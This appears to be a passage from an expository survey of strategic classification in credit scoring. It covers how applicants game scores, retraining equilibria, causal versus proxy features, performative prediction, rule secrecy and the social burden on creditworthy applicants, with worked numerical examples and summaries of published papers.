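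In Ball's model, each applicant has a natural level and a private gaming ability for every feature. Ball assumes that these abilities are unrelated to quality and to the natural levels. If everyone has the same abilities, the lender loses no information, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's basic case. Ball proves that if abilities vary separately on every feature, a lender that sees the features itself loses some information in every equilibrium, including those with nonlinear rules. It loses more when a good score is worth more to applicants, because they game more.

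Hiding the features helps because a lender who sees only the total score cannot pick out the underweighted feature and restore its weight. But the lender can still rescale the total. If the company underweighted every feature, the lender would notice that an extra point of score meant more than an extra point of quality and would scale all the scores up. The company therefore has to overweight some features to make up for the ones it underweights, which requires at least two features. The worked example has only one, so the lender can work out its value from the score, and the slope returns to 1.89.

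Ball's main illustration has two features that are equally good guides to quality, with gaming ability twice as spread out on the second. Quality has a variance of 1. Solving Ball's equations for this case gives these weights:

| Situation | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.3333 |
| Lender sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
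| Lender sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3765 |
| Lender can commit to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

If the lender could see the features behind the score in the third row, it would choose weights of about 0.335 and 0.289. The score therefore overweights the first feature and underweights the second. In general, Ball finds that a score should most underweight features on which gaming ability varies a lot and the natural level is otherwise a precise guide to quality. Similarly, Frankel and Kartik conclude that if the length of a credit history is harder to manipulate than card utilisation, a credit score should give history length relatively more weight than a refit would.

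The gains in this illustration are small. Hiding the features removes only about 1 per cent of the error that gaming adds, and full commitment removes about 5 per cent. Both gains also depend on the lender using only the score, since a lender that also buys the applicant's full credit report can make its own prediction. Applicants benefit from commitment because they spend less on gaming. Ball is less sure about the effect of keeping the formula secret. Secrecy could discourage everyone from gaming, but if applicants made different guesses about the formula, their responses would vary more and the score would become less accurate.

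### When low scorers gain most

In all these models an extra point is worth the same to everyone, but in lending its value depends on the borrower's risk. Gamba and Hennessy (2024) show this in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* with a lender that uses predicted repayment to set interest rates, charging each borrower just enough to break even on average. If the lender recovers half the loan after a default and could otherwise earn nothing on its money, a borrower with a 50 per cent chance of repaying pays 50 per cent interest. At a 60 per cent chance the rate is 33 per cent, at 80 it is 12.5 and at 90 it is 5.6. Ten more points of predicted repayment save the borrower who starts at 50 per cent about 17 percentage points of interest, and the borrower who starts at 80 per cent about 7.

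Borrowers with low scores therefore game the most. Gamba and Hennessy prove this for logit models, the kind used for standard credit scores, and for the closely related probit models.

Gamba and Hennessy then consider a lender that posts the coefficients from clean data, lets borrowers respond and estimates the model again. If the true feature predicted repayment, the coefficients always change, and the intercept or the slope must fall, because borrowers now show better features but are no more likely to repay. Goodhart's law does not hold if the true feature carried no information about repayment. The estimates then stay the same whatever the lender posts, because gaming cannot make the feature predictive.

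When a score is refitted after gaming, its slope can rise while its intercept falls. Suppose one borrower has a true feature of 1 and inflates it to 1.5, while a safer borrower has 3 and shows 3.1. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.6, so each unit of the visible gap represents a larger difference in risk, and the refitted slope is 25 per cent higher. The visible gap also shrinks in Frankel and Kartik's model when the people with the worst features are the best at gaming.

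At a retraining equilibrium, the slope on an informative feature cannot be zero. If the lender ignored the feature, nobody would game it, the data would be clean again, and the next refit would give it a nonzero slope.

### Getting everyone to game

Gamba and Hennessy's most surprising result concerns gaming that is all or nothing. The worked example can illustrate it if each applicant must either raise *x* by exactly 0.5 or leave it alone, at a cost of 0.8 for half of them and 1.1 for the rest. At a slope of 2, raising *x* gains an applicant 1 point, so only the half with the lower cost do it, and the added error is 0.25, as before.

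The lender could lower the slope to just under 1.6, where the move is worth less than 0.8 and nobody games. The added error would fall to about 0.16, all from giving the feature too little weight. Or the lender could raise the slope to just over 2.2, where the move is worth more than 1.1 and everybody games. All scores would then rise by the same 1.1, which the lender could subtract from the intercept, and the only added error would be the 0.04 from a slightly steep slope. If the second group's cost were 1.5 instead of 1.1, it would take a slope of 3 to get them to game, the added error would be 1, and lowering the slope would be better.

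In Gamba and Hennessy's simulations, few borrowers game when the clean slope is low, and the best commitment rule sets an even lower slope to discourage those few. When the clean slope is high, most borrowers already game, so the best rule sets a higher slope to get the others to game too. If gaming is so easy that everyone does it anyway, the lender can keep the clean slope, lower the intercept and predict as accurately as if gaming were impossible.

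This is consistent with the reasoning behind underweighting. In both cases the learner loses accuracy because people differ in how much they game, not because they game a lot. A flatter slope usually shrinks those differences, but when gaming is all-or-nothing, a steeper slope sometimes shrinks them more. The lender will also want to abandon Gamba and Hennessy's rule after promising to follow it. Once everyone has gamed in response to a slope of 2.2, a slope of 2 fits the data best, but if applicants expect a slope of 2, the half with higher gaming costs stop gaming.

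In the modified example, applicants spend an average of 0.95 each at the steep slope and nothing at the flat one, so a planner who counted that spending would choose the flat slope. The benefit to the lender may also be slight. In the simulations, once the lender has adjusted its coefficients, gaming lowers the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by at most about 0.0001 per borrower, and the average log-likelihood per borrower is roughly −0.65.

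The result also depends on the all-or-nothing choice. With quadratic costs, Gamba and Hennessy find that the commitment rule and the retraining equilibrium are almost identical. Another version of the paper, presented at the Northern Finance Association, uses only quadratic costs and lets borrowers differ in how much they care about interest rates. In that version, the best commitment rule discourages gaming, with a slightly lower slope and a slightly higher intercept.

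Borrowers can game a credit file in both ways. They can pay down any part of a card balance before the lender checks, which is a matter of degree, or join a relative's old account, which is a yes-or-no decision. Raising the slope can only draw in people who are able to game but have so far not found it worthwhile, so a borrower with no such relative cannot use the second method at any slope.

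## Predictive features, causal features and the true structure

In the models so far, every response to a score was gaming. Real borrowers can also become more creditworthy, as some do after seeing their credit score. This makes it useful to know which features are causal, because rewarding those features can produce better borrowers as well as higher scores. But lenders often cannot tell from records of past loans which features are causal, and a lender that cares only about accurate predictions has little reason to find out.

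### Two features that always agree

Suppose repayment *y* equals a feature *x*₁, and a second feature *x*₂ has so far always equalled *x*₁. For example, *x*₁ might measure how far people have paid down their debts, and *x*₂ how long they have gone without applying for new credit, each on a suitable scale. Then *x*₁ is a causal feature and *x*₂ is a proxy.

A lender with the weights (1, 0) uses only *x*₁, while one with (½, ½) averages *x*₁ and *x*₂. Both predict every past loan perfectly, as do (0, 1) and any other pair of weights that add up to 1. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these pairs. A lender that cares only about prediction error has no reason to prefer one, and its choice may depend on its statistical method. Ridge regression with a very light penalty would give almost exactly (½, ½), because that pair has the smallest sum of squares of these pairs.

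Suppose that moving either feature by *a* costs an applicant ½*a*². Under (½, ½), the best response is to move each feature by 0.5. Each move raises the score by 0.25 and costs 0.125, but only the change in *x*₁ raises repayment. Because applicants do not take repayment into account, they do as well under (0, 1) as under (1, 0), and if *x*₂ cost less to move, they would prefer the lender to use *x*₂ alone. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, make the same point about their own model, in which agents prefer the learner to emphasise whatever is easy to change.

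What the lender learns by refitting depends on who changes what.

| Response to the weights (½, ½) | Effect on predictions | Result of refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves both features by 0.5 | None, as score and repayment both rise by 0.5 | Any weights that add up to 1 still fit |
| Some applicants move only *x*₂ | Their scores are 0.25 too high | Only (1, 0) fits |
| Everyone moves only *x*₂ | Every score is 0.25 too high | Any weights that add up to 1 fit, with a suitable intercept |

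In the second row, *x*₂ is larger than *x*₁ for some applicants and equal to it for the rest, while repayment equals *x*₁ for all of them. Any weight on *x*₂ therefore produces errors for one group that no intercept can remove without creating errors for the other. In the third row, *x*₂ exceeds *x*₁ by the same amount for every applicant, so the lender can keep the weights (½, ½) and restore perfect predictions by subtracting 0.25 from every score. Differences in gaming ability reduced the lender's information in the one-feature models, but here they add to it because the lender can compare the gamed feature with one that nobody has gamed.

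The lender can also lose what it has learned. Once it uses (1, 0), everybody raises *x*₁ by 1 and nobody raises *x*₂. In the newest data, *x*₁ then exceeds *x*₂ by the same amount for everyone, and (½, ½) fits as well as (1, 0) if the intercept goes up by 0.5. A lender that refits only on its latest loans is therefore again unable to tell the two sets of weights apart.

### Gaming and improvement on a causal graph

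A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) use one to define gaming and improvement in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. In their example, a software company looks at job applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Its records could look the same whether contributing makes people better programmers or good programmers simply contribute more. In the first case, the arrow runs from contributions to skill, and applicants who contribute more to impress the company also become better programmers. In the second, the arrow runs from skill to contributions, and contributing more doesn't change an applicant's skill.

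For a rule *f*, Miller and colleagues define improvement as

*I*(*f*) = average outcome after people respond to *f* − average outcome before

If this difference is positive, they say the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, they say it encourages gaming. The "after" average is counterfactual: it is the average outcome the same people would have if they changed their features in response to the rule. In the two-feature example, the difference for the rule (½, ½) is 0.5 if everyone moves both features and zero if they move only *x*₂. The definition classifies rules rather than individual people. A rule counts as encouraging gaming even if nobody responds to it, or if it makes some people better risks and others worse by the same amount.

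Whether a rule encourages improvement or gaming depends not only on whether it uses causal features or proxies, but also on how hard those features are to change. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a cause affects the outcome, the outcome affects a symptom, and the rule uses only the symptom. If changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than changing the symptom alone, people will change both and the outcome will improve. For instance, a lender might reward applicants whose bank accounts are never overdrawn. Even if overdrafts don't themselves cause missed payments, the easiest way to avoid them may be to spend less.

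Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires solving a causal problem. Their argument uses a hypothetical program that takes any data and any costs of changing each variable, and either produces such a rule or reports that none exists. Someone who knew which variables were directly linked, but not which caused which, could use the program to find out. To test the link between contributions and skill, they would enter skill as the outcome and set the costs so that people could change only their contributions. The program would find a rule if contributions cause skill, and report that none exists if skill causes contributions, because changing contributions would then have no effect on skill. Repeating this for every linked pair gives the direction of every causal link, which observational data alone generally cannot establish.

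The proof assumes that some change in a cause will raise the average of whatever it affects. This can fail, for example if a feature makes outcomes more spread out without raising their average, but Miller and colleagues show that it holds in a broad class of standard models. The theorem rules out a method that always finds good incentives from past data and costs alone, without any causal reasoning. They say it is not a hardness result in itself. A lender can get causal knowledge in other ways, including by experiment.

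### Learning causes from people's responses

A lender runs an experiment whenever it publishes a scoring rule, because the rule changes what people do. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, use this to get around the obstacle. Their learner first measures the average outcome when no feature is rewarded. It then publishes rules that each reward one feature, and records how much the average outcome rises under each. In the two-feature example, a weight of 1 on *x*₁ alone would raise repayment by 1, and the same weight on *x*₂ alone would not change it. The learner sets its final weights in proportion to these gains, which gives (1, 0).

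The learner doesn't have to know how hard it is for people to change their features, or even how many relevant features it cannot see. It can run all the trials at once on separate groups of people. But with 20 features it needs 21 groups, most of which will be scored by a rule that predicts badly, and it must then wait for the outcomes. Shavit and colleagues recommend their methods mainly where this delay is short, and mention short-term creditworthiness as a suitable case. With a standard credit score, each round would take about two years.

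Bechavod and colleagues doubt that a bank would want to lend while ignoring most of what it knows about a customer. They ask whether ordinary refitting could find the causal features instead. In their model, the learner posts a set of weights and a batch of agents arrives. Each agent has a budget and uses all of it to change the one feature that raises the score most per unit of budget. The learner sees the changed features and the true outcomes, refits by least squares on all the data so far, and posts new weights for the next batch.

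A large weight on a proxy encourages people to change the proxy. This doesn't change the outcome, so the correlation weakens and the next refit reduces the weight. If the feature is causal, changing it improves the outcome as the model predicted, and the refit keeps the weight. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones for every feature that enough agents have changed. With a few large batches, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents make it about ten times smaller.

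The guarantee covers only features that somebody has changed, and refitting may never give anyone a reason to change the others. In one example, two features have true effects of 1 and 2, and the learner starts with more weight on the weaker one. All the agents change that feature, and the learner correctly estimates its effect as 1. It has no evidence about the other feature. If it breaks ties in a common way, by choosing the smallest weights that fit the data, it gives that feature a weight of zero, and nobody ever changes the feature with the larger effect. The proposed remedy is to put a large weight on any feature whose effect the data don't reveal, so that agents try every feature in turn. For a lender, that would mean offering good terms to people who improve something whose effect it doesn't know, and possibly mispricing a whole batch of loans.

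Several of the assumptions are hard to meet in lending. Agents must not all change the same features in the same proportions, as they do in the first row of the table, where everyone moves both features equally. The learner also has the average features from a period without gaming and does not refit its intercept, which is why the model can recover the causal weights even when everyone moves only *x*₂, as in the third row. A lender has to refit its intercept, because otherwise a recession that lowered everyone's repayment could look like gaming. In the model, changing one feature also leaves the others unchanged, but closing a credit card reduces a borrower's total limit and so raises utilisation.

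The most serious assumption is that every change is real. Bechavod and colleagues allow a student to study for an exam but not to cheat, since cheating would not affect the mastery that the exam should reflect. Borrowers can cheat in a similar way on a causal feature. Suppose that some applicants pay down their debts for a day and then borrow the money back, which raises the recorded *x*₁ by 0.5 but changes neither their real debts nor *x*₂. Repayment now matches *x*₂ for everybody, but matches the recorded *x*₁ only for those who did nothing. Refitting gives the weights (0, 1). These weights predict best as long as nobody manipulates *x*₂, but a lender that read them as causes would conclude that debt doesn't matter and that putting off applications does.

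### Which effort a rule can encourage

A lender that knows the causes may still be unable to reward them, because it sees people's features but not the actions that produced them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study this problem in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their model, agents divide a fixed amount of effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more features, and the evaluator chooses how the features count toward the score.

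Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Students can study, which raises both grades, or they can cheat on the test and copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each grade, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, students cheat. If the two count equally, students study, because an hour of studying earns 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3. They do so even though studying is the slower way to raise either grade alone.

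The general condition compares the effort of studying with the effort of getting the same grades dishonestly. Here, replacing an hour of study takes two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying. That is more than an hour in total, so some set of weights will make students study. If each trick added 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get anyone to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any number of actions and features, this kind of comparison determines whether a scoring rule that rewards higher features can produce a given pattern of effort. They also show that if some such rule can produce it, a simple weighted sum can too.

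In credit, the equivalent of studying is spending less, which lowers card balances and makes people less likely to need new loans. Paying off a card for a day improves only utilisation, and postponing an application improves only the record of inquiries. A lender that rewards both features may therefore get more real improvement than one that relies on whichever predicts better. Once these tricks become easy enough, adjusting the weights will not help, and the lender needs a feature that is harder to fake, such as two years of past balances.

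Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each feature. Miller and colleagues point out that knowing which efforts lead to improvement is itself causal knowledge. Borrowers may know even less than the evaluator. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to accept-or-refuse decisions and to agents who may not fully understand the rule or the causal graph.

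### When prediction, improvement and causal knowledge conflict

Shavit and colleagues separate three aims a learner might have: to predict outcomes after people respond, to get people to improve, and to estimate the true effect of each feature. They illustrate how these aims conflict with a hypothetical car insurer that can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. In the example, only defensive driving and the motorcycle licence directly reduce accident costs.

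If the insurer wants safer drivers, it should reward car ownership, because people who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it, although owning a car does not itself prevent accidents. If it wants accurate predictions, it can use minivan ownership, since minivan drivers are often worried parents, although buying a minivan would not make anybody safer. If it wants to estimate causal effects, it should give weight to holding a motorcycle licence, because what people learn about motorcyclists makes them slightly safer. But learning to ride also gives them a taste for thrills, which does twice as much harm as the licence does good. Rewarding the licence would therefore cause more accidents, even though the insurer had estimated the licence's effect correctly.

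The conflict arises because an important cause is hidden. The insurer can influence defensive driving only through features connected to it, and the connection that helps prediction differs from the one that helps improvement. A lender is in a similar position because a standard credit file leaves out income and savings. In ordinary regression, proxies pick up the effect of missing causes, which makes predictions more accurate until people change the proxies.

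Shavit and colleagues state that if the learner can see every causal feature, the true effects are the best weights for prediction, estimation and improvement. This is right for prediction and estimation, but their own formula shows that other weights can produce more improvement. Suppose two features each raise repayment by 1 per unit, and each unit of weight leads applicants to raise the first by 4 units and the second by 1. The true weights, (1, 1), raise repayment by 5. Weights of about 1.37 and 0.34 raise it by 5.8 and have the same sum of squares, which is the measure Shavit and colleagues use to limit the size of a rule. A lender that mainly wants better borrowers should therefore put extra weight on causes that are easy to improve, although this makes its predictions less accurate.

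### Using only causal features

Despite these results, a lender can lose accuracy by dropping its proxies, as Shavit and colleagues show. If people's responses are unrelated to their original features, the prediction error consists of the error on the original data and the error in predicting how much the responses change the outcome. Proxies can reduce the first error and increase the second. Whether they lower the total error depends on how many people respond and how much those people change.

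Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) work out the balance for a bank in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. In their illustration, income causes repayment, while education only predicts it, because a hidden factor such as social background affects both education and repayment. One of their numerical examples fits this case, with income spread evenly from −1 to 1. Half the applicants have a hidden advantage and repay if their income is at least −0.5, and the other half repay only if it is at least 0. People with the advantage also have more education on average. Raising either feature by 1 takes one unit of effort, and the table shows how the share of wrong decisions varies with how much effort applicants are willing to make to get a loan.

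| Most an applicant will spend | Income only, cut-off at 0 | Income and education, fitted to clean data | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 7.7% | 7.7%, uses both |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 9.6% | 6.3%, uses both |
| 0.5 | 0% | 16.2% | 0%, income only |

If nobody responds to the rule, dropping education raises the error rate from 7.7 to 12.5 per cent, because education carries information about the hidden advantage. If applicants will spend up to 0.5, the income-only rule makes no mistakes. Everyone with an income between −0.5 and 0 raises it to 0, where people repay whether or not they have the advantage. Those below −0.5 cannot reach 0 within that limit and would not have repaid.

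The rule fitted to clean data does badly in the last row, although nobody fakes their education. Education is as hard to change as income and has less weight in the rule, so applicants raise only their income. But a well-educated applicant needs less income to qualify, and some stop raising it before they reach the level at which they would repay. A proxy can therefore cause bad loans just by reducing how much applicants must really improve to qualify.

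In this example, the best rule still uses the proxy when applicants adapt only a little. Once they are willing to spend one-third, the best rule switches abruptly to the income-only cut-off, and no linear rule that includes education beats it. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that a rule based only on causal features can be error-free if the hidden factor matters only within a limited range of those features and applicants are willing to do what it takes to get beyond that range. The same rule remains error-free if applicants become even more determined, which is not guaranteed for a rule that relies on the proxy.

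They also consider a hidden factor that affects everyone's chance of repaying, whatever their income, so no rule can predict repayment perfectly. A model that uses only causal features loses the information in the proxy, but its added error is limited, and the relationship it learned from clean data still holds after people respond to the model. A model that uses the proxy can have an unlimited error, partly because the error is measured by cross-entropy loss, which penalises a confident wrong prediction without any upper bound. In simulations, the proxy model did much worse when the proxy was far easier to change than the causal feature, and slightly better when it was far harder.

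The protection depends on the hidden factor being unrelated to income. Social background probably affects income as well as education. If it does, the relationship between income and repayment in past data partly reflects background and might change when people raise their incomes, so even a model built only on true causes could mispredict repayment.

Applicants lose in the short run when a bank begins to allow for their responses, because it approves fewer of them. In the example with a limit of 0.5, the share it accepts falls from about 87 to 75 per cent. But under the old rule, about 16 per cent of all applicants would have received a loan and failed to repay it, and default hurts the borrower too. Góis and colleagues calculate that applicants are better off on average under the stricter rule if the harm to them from a default is more than about 0.43, when the benefit of getting a loan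 is 0.5. The interests of the bank and its applicants can therefore align even if a borrower who defaults still gains slightly from the loan. However, some of those turned away would have repaid under the old rule.

Góis and colleagues repeated their simulations with the incomes and ages of applicants in a public credit-risk data set, using age as the proxy, and saw the same patterns. They still simulated the hidden factor, the repayments and the responses, so the experiment shows that the patterns also appear with realistic incomes and ages, but not that real borrowers behave this way.

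Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, avoid sorting features into causes and proxies. They assume that people who change their features become as likely to succeed as people with those features in clean data. With only one feature, the best cut-off lies between the best one for people who never respond and the best one for people who only game. In the earlier example, people above 10 repay and applicants will move up by as much as 2 to be accepted, so a lender facing pure gaming had to set its cut-off at 12. If moving up makes people repay, a cut-off just above 10 also works, and the lender can safely accept nearly everyone who started above 8.

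Shrivastava and colleagues recommend that a lender that cannot estimate how much people improve use the rule designed for pure gaming. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best such rule makes no more errors than the best rule that ignores responses. On FICO's data about home-equity credit lines, the error rate after people responded was 38.9 per cent for an ordinary classifier, 32.5 per cent for one that allowed for gaming, and 22.0 per cent for one that also allowed for improvement. The recommendation worked less well on law-school data, where the error rate was 30.1 per cent for the classifier that allowed only for gaming and 5.3 per cent for the ordinary one. The theorem compares only the best possible rules, and a trained classifier may make more errors than those.

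The larger problem is the assumption that clean data show what will happen to people who change. In the two-feature example, clean data contain nobody whose *x*₂ is larger than their *x*₁, so a model with weights (½, ½) would count half of any increase in *x*₂ as real improvement. The credit-line test could not reveal this mistake, because Shrivastava and colleagues generated the post-response outcomes with a model fitted to the same kind of data.

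## Simulated borrowers on real credit data: retraining, secrecy and the cost to applicants

Shrivastava and colleagues' test is typical of the field in combining real credit records with simulated borrower responses. Such tests can show what follows from an assumption about borrowers, but not whether the assumption is true. Most researchers in this area ask whether a lender can counter gaming just by refitting its score repeatedly or keeping it secret, and how much its defences harm applicants who would have repaid anyway.

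### When refitting settles down

In the earlier example with one feature, refitting reached a retraining equilibrium within a few rounds, but only because gaming was fairly expensive. Suppose the half of applicants who can game have a cost of *c* = 0.25 instead of 4. After they respond to a slope of *b*, the best-fitting slope is

2/(1 + 4*b*²)

If the lender starts with the clean slope of 2, those applicants each move the feature by 8 units. That makes the feature almost useless, so the refit cuts the slope to 0.12. At that slope they move it by about half a unit, so the next data look nearly clean and the slope rises back to 1.9. The slope ends up alternating between about 1.87 and 0.13, and never reaches the equilibrium at 0.69. In this example, the slope settles only if *c* is above 0.5.

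Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general condition for refitting to converge. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. This covers gaming, but also cases such as a high interest rate that makes a risky borrower more likely to default. They write *D*(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and call the data ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

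*W*₁(*D*(θ), *D*(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The left-hand side is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the cases in one data set must move to turn it into the other. The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. If ε is 0.1, changing one coefficient by 1 moves cases by at most 0.1 on average.

Refitting converges if ε is less than γ/β. Here γ and β describe the loss function, the measure of error that the lender minimises. A larger γ means that the loss curves upward more sharply around its minimum, so a given shift in the data moves the best-fitting model less. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Together, these properties ensure that each refit changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the previous refit did. If that ratio is one half, the changes shrink to about a thousandth of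 their original size after ten refits.

Above the limit, refitting may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it never does. In one, the outcome is 0 whenever the learner predicts ½ or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so every refit reverses the last one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same requirements and notes that refitting is not guaranteed to converge if any of them fails.

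Even if refitting converges, a commitment rule can be more accurate, as in the earlier example. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to lending. Suppose half of all borrowers would have a 70 per cent chance of defaulting and the other half a 30 per cent chance. Borrowers who look risky pay more interest, so each point the lender's prediction is above or below 50 per cent moves the true rate a fifth of a point in the same direction. At the retraining equilibrium, the lender correctly predicts 75 and 25 per cent. If it predicts 83 and 17 per cent instead, the true rates become 77 and 23. The predictions no longer match the true rates, but by causing more of the riskier borrowers to default and fewer of the safer ones, they make outcomes easier to predict, and the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

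This second rule is the commitment rule. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it is close to any retraining equilibrium if the data are not very sensitive to the model. The distance is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how much the loss can change as the data change.

Researchers tested refitting on a public credit-scoring data set from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. Their sample contained 18,357 borrowers, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted, and ten features, each with a standard deviation of 1. In each round, the simulated lender refitted a logit model with a Ridge penalty. The simulated borrowers could change three features: their use of credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. They wanted a low predicted risk but faced quadratic costs, so each borrower's best response was to move each of these features by ε times its coefficient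 in the model. These changes did not affect anyone's true chance of default.

When ε was small, the model stopped changing after a few refits, and when ε was large, it never settled. The theorem explains little of this. In the simulation γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so convergence is guaranteed only if ε is below about 0.027. At that level, a borrower facing a coefficient of 1 would move the feature by less than 3 per cent of a standard deviation. Of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 met the condition. They also tried adjusting the coefficients a little in each round instead of refitting fully. None of their values met the condition for that method, but the model still converged for the small ones. The conditions are therefore much stricter than these data require, and a lender could not use them to find out whether its own score will settle.

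High values of ε are unrealistic for a different reason. One published run uses ε = 80, at which a coefficient of only 0.05 moves a feature by four standard deviations. The formula does not limit such changes, but real card utilisation cannot fall below zero.

Refitting is also slow. At two years a round, ten refits of a standard credit score would take about twenty years. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that a learner can converge in a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the example with *c* = 0.25, a lender that combines its two latest rounds, with a separate intercept for each, does eventually settle at 0.69, but it needs more than twenty refits to get close.

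### Keeping the rule secret

A lender can try to prevent gaming, rather than adapt to it, by hiding its scoring rule. The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that fears of gaming after disclosure are overstated. They say the danger depends on how closely a rule's features are tied to what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. In credit, the danger varies by feature. An applicant who knows the rule can lower their card utilisation by paying off a card for a day, but can usually do little but wait to lengthen their credit history.

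Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, make a different case against secrecy, which applies even when people can game. Applicants who cannot see the rule try to work it out. They can find plenty of advice online about raising a credit score, and in Germany a project called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers in order to reverse-engineer the secret score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau. The lender then faces applicants who respond to a guess. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

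error(*f*, *f̂*) − error(*f*, *f*)

where *f* is the lender's rule and *f̂* is what applicants believe it to be. The first term is the lender's error when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is its error when they respond to the real rule.

If applicants guess a hidden cut-off slightly wrong, the lender can end up refusing many who would have repaid. In the earlier example, applicants repay if their number is above 10, and they will spend up to 2 to raise it, so the lender's best published cut-off is 12. Suppose the lender hides the cut-off and applicants guess 11.5. Those between 9.5 and 11.5 move up to 11.5, and the lender refuses them. Those between 11.5 and 12 do nothing because they think they already qualify, and the lender refuses them too. It has turned away everybody between 10 and 12, all of whom would have repaid. A guess of 11.99 would have the same result. Guessing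 too high does less harm. If applicants believe the cut-off is 12.5, only those between 10 and 10.5 lose out, because they think they can't reach it.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that everybody whose result changes because of secrecy goes from acceptance to refusal, because applicants who know the rule will meet it whenever doing so is worth the effort. The lender benefits when those people would have defaulted and loses when they would have repaid. It must lose overall if secrecy causes more than twice as many refusals as the number of wrong decisions the lender would make with an open rule.

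Secrecy can still help a lender that has not allowed for gaming. If it publishes a naive cut-off of 10, it lends to everybody above 8. If it hides that cut-off and applicants guess 9.5, the bad risks raise their number to 9.5 at most, and the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted. Ghalme and colleagues accept that a naive lender with a secret rule can sometimes do better than the best transparent one. They warn against setting a higher cut-off to allow for gaming and then hiding what applicants need to do to clear it.

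They first measured how much secrecy raised the lender's error rate in an artificial population with one normally distributed feature. The increase was about 50 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few examples of the lender's decisions. With about 100 examples it levelled off at 30 points, even though applicants' guesses of the cutoff were by then almost right. Nearly half of this population would repay but had to raise their feature to qualify, so a slightly low guess was enough to shut them out.

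Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. They let applicants change six features, including card utilisation, credit inquiries and the length of their credit history. Each applicant saw a random sample of other people's features and results, fitted a model to them, and chose the changes that would serve them best if that model were the lender's rule. The lender used Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which assumes that applicants know the actual rule.

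With an open rule, the lender was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on ungamed data, which got 84 per cent of cases right. When the rule was secret and applicants had seen few examples, its accuracy was about 9 points lower, as low as if nobody had responded. It was still about 4 points lower when each applicant had seen 4,096 examples. With 1,024 examples, most of the applicants who changed their features moved them in the right direction, but many stopped short of the cut-off.

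Prosper's records also show which users had social links with each other. Ghalme and colleagues used these links to work out what applicants could have learned from people up to two links away. One woman already qualified for a loan, but the lender had refused almost everyone she knew. She drew the wrong conclusion from their cases, changed her features and lost the loan. Another applicant could have reached the cut-off with small changes, but had few contacts and wrongly thought the changes needed were too large to be worth trying. A secret rule therefore favours people who know many other borrowers.

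Ghalme and colleagues took Prosper's own risk ratings as the correct answers, so accuracy in this test means agreement with another score, not success in predicting repayment. The accuracy lost to secrecy also depends on the lender's mistaken belief that applicants know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender that can predict applicants' guesses about the rule can learn a good one in much the usual way. Credit scoring in the United States falls between the full disclosure and secrecy they compare, since only the main factors are public. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's experiment in Kenya measured how much worse a rule performs when it is disclosed to real people.

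### What the defences cost people who would repay

A published cut-off of 12 prevents bad loans in the example, but people between 10 and 12 have to pay for that, although they would have repaid anyway. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. It is the smallest amount that a person who would repay must spend to be accepted, averaged over all such people:

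burden(*f*) = average of min *c*(*x*, *x*′) over people who would repay

where the minimum covers every set of features *x*′ that the rule *f* accepts. The measure includes the cost of reaching the cut-off whether or not somebody decides to pay it. The table shows what happens in the example if applicants' natural numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 20.

| Cut-off | Who gets a loan | Wrong decisions, share of applicants | Social burden |
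|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone above 8 | 10% | 0 |
| 11 | Everyone above 9 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 12 | Everyone above 10 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 13 | Everyone above 11 | 5% | 0.45 |

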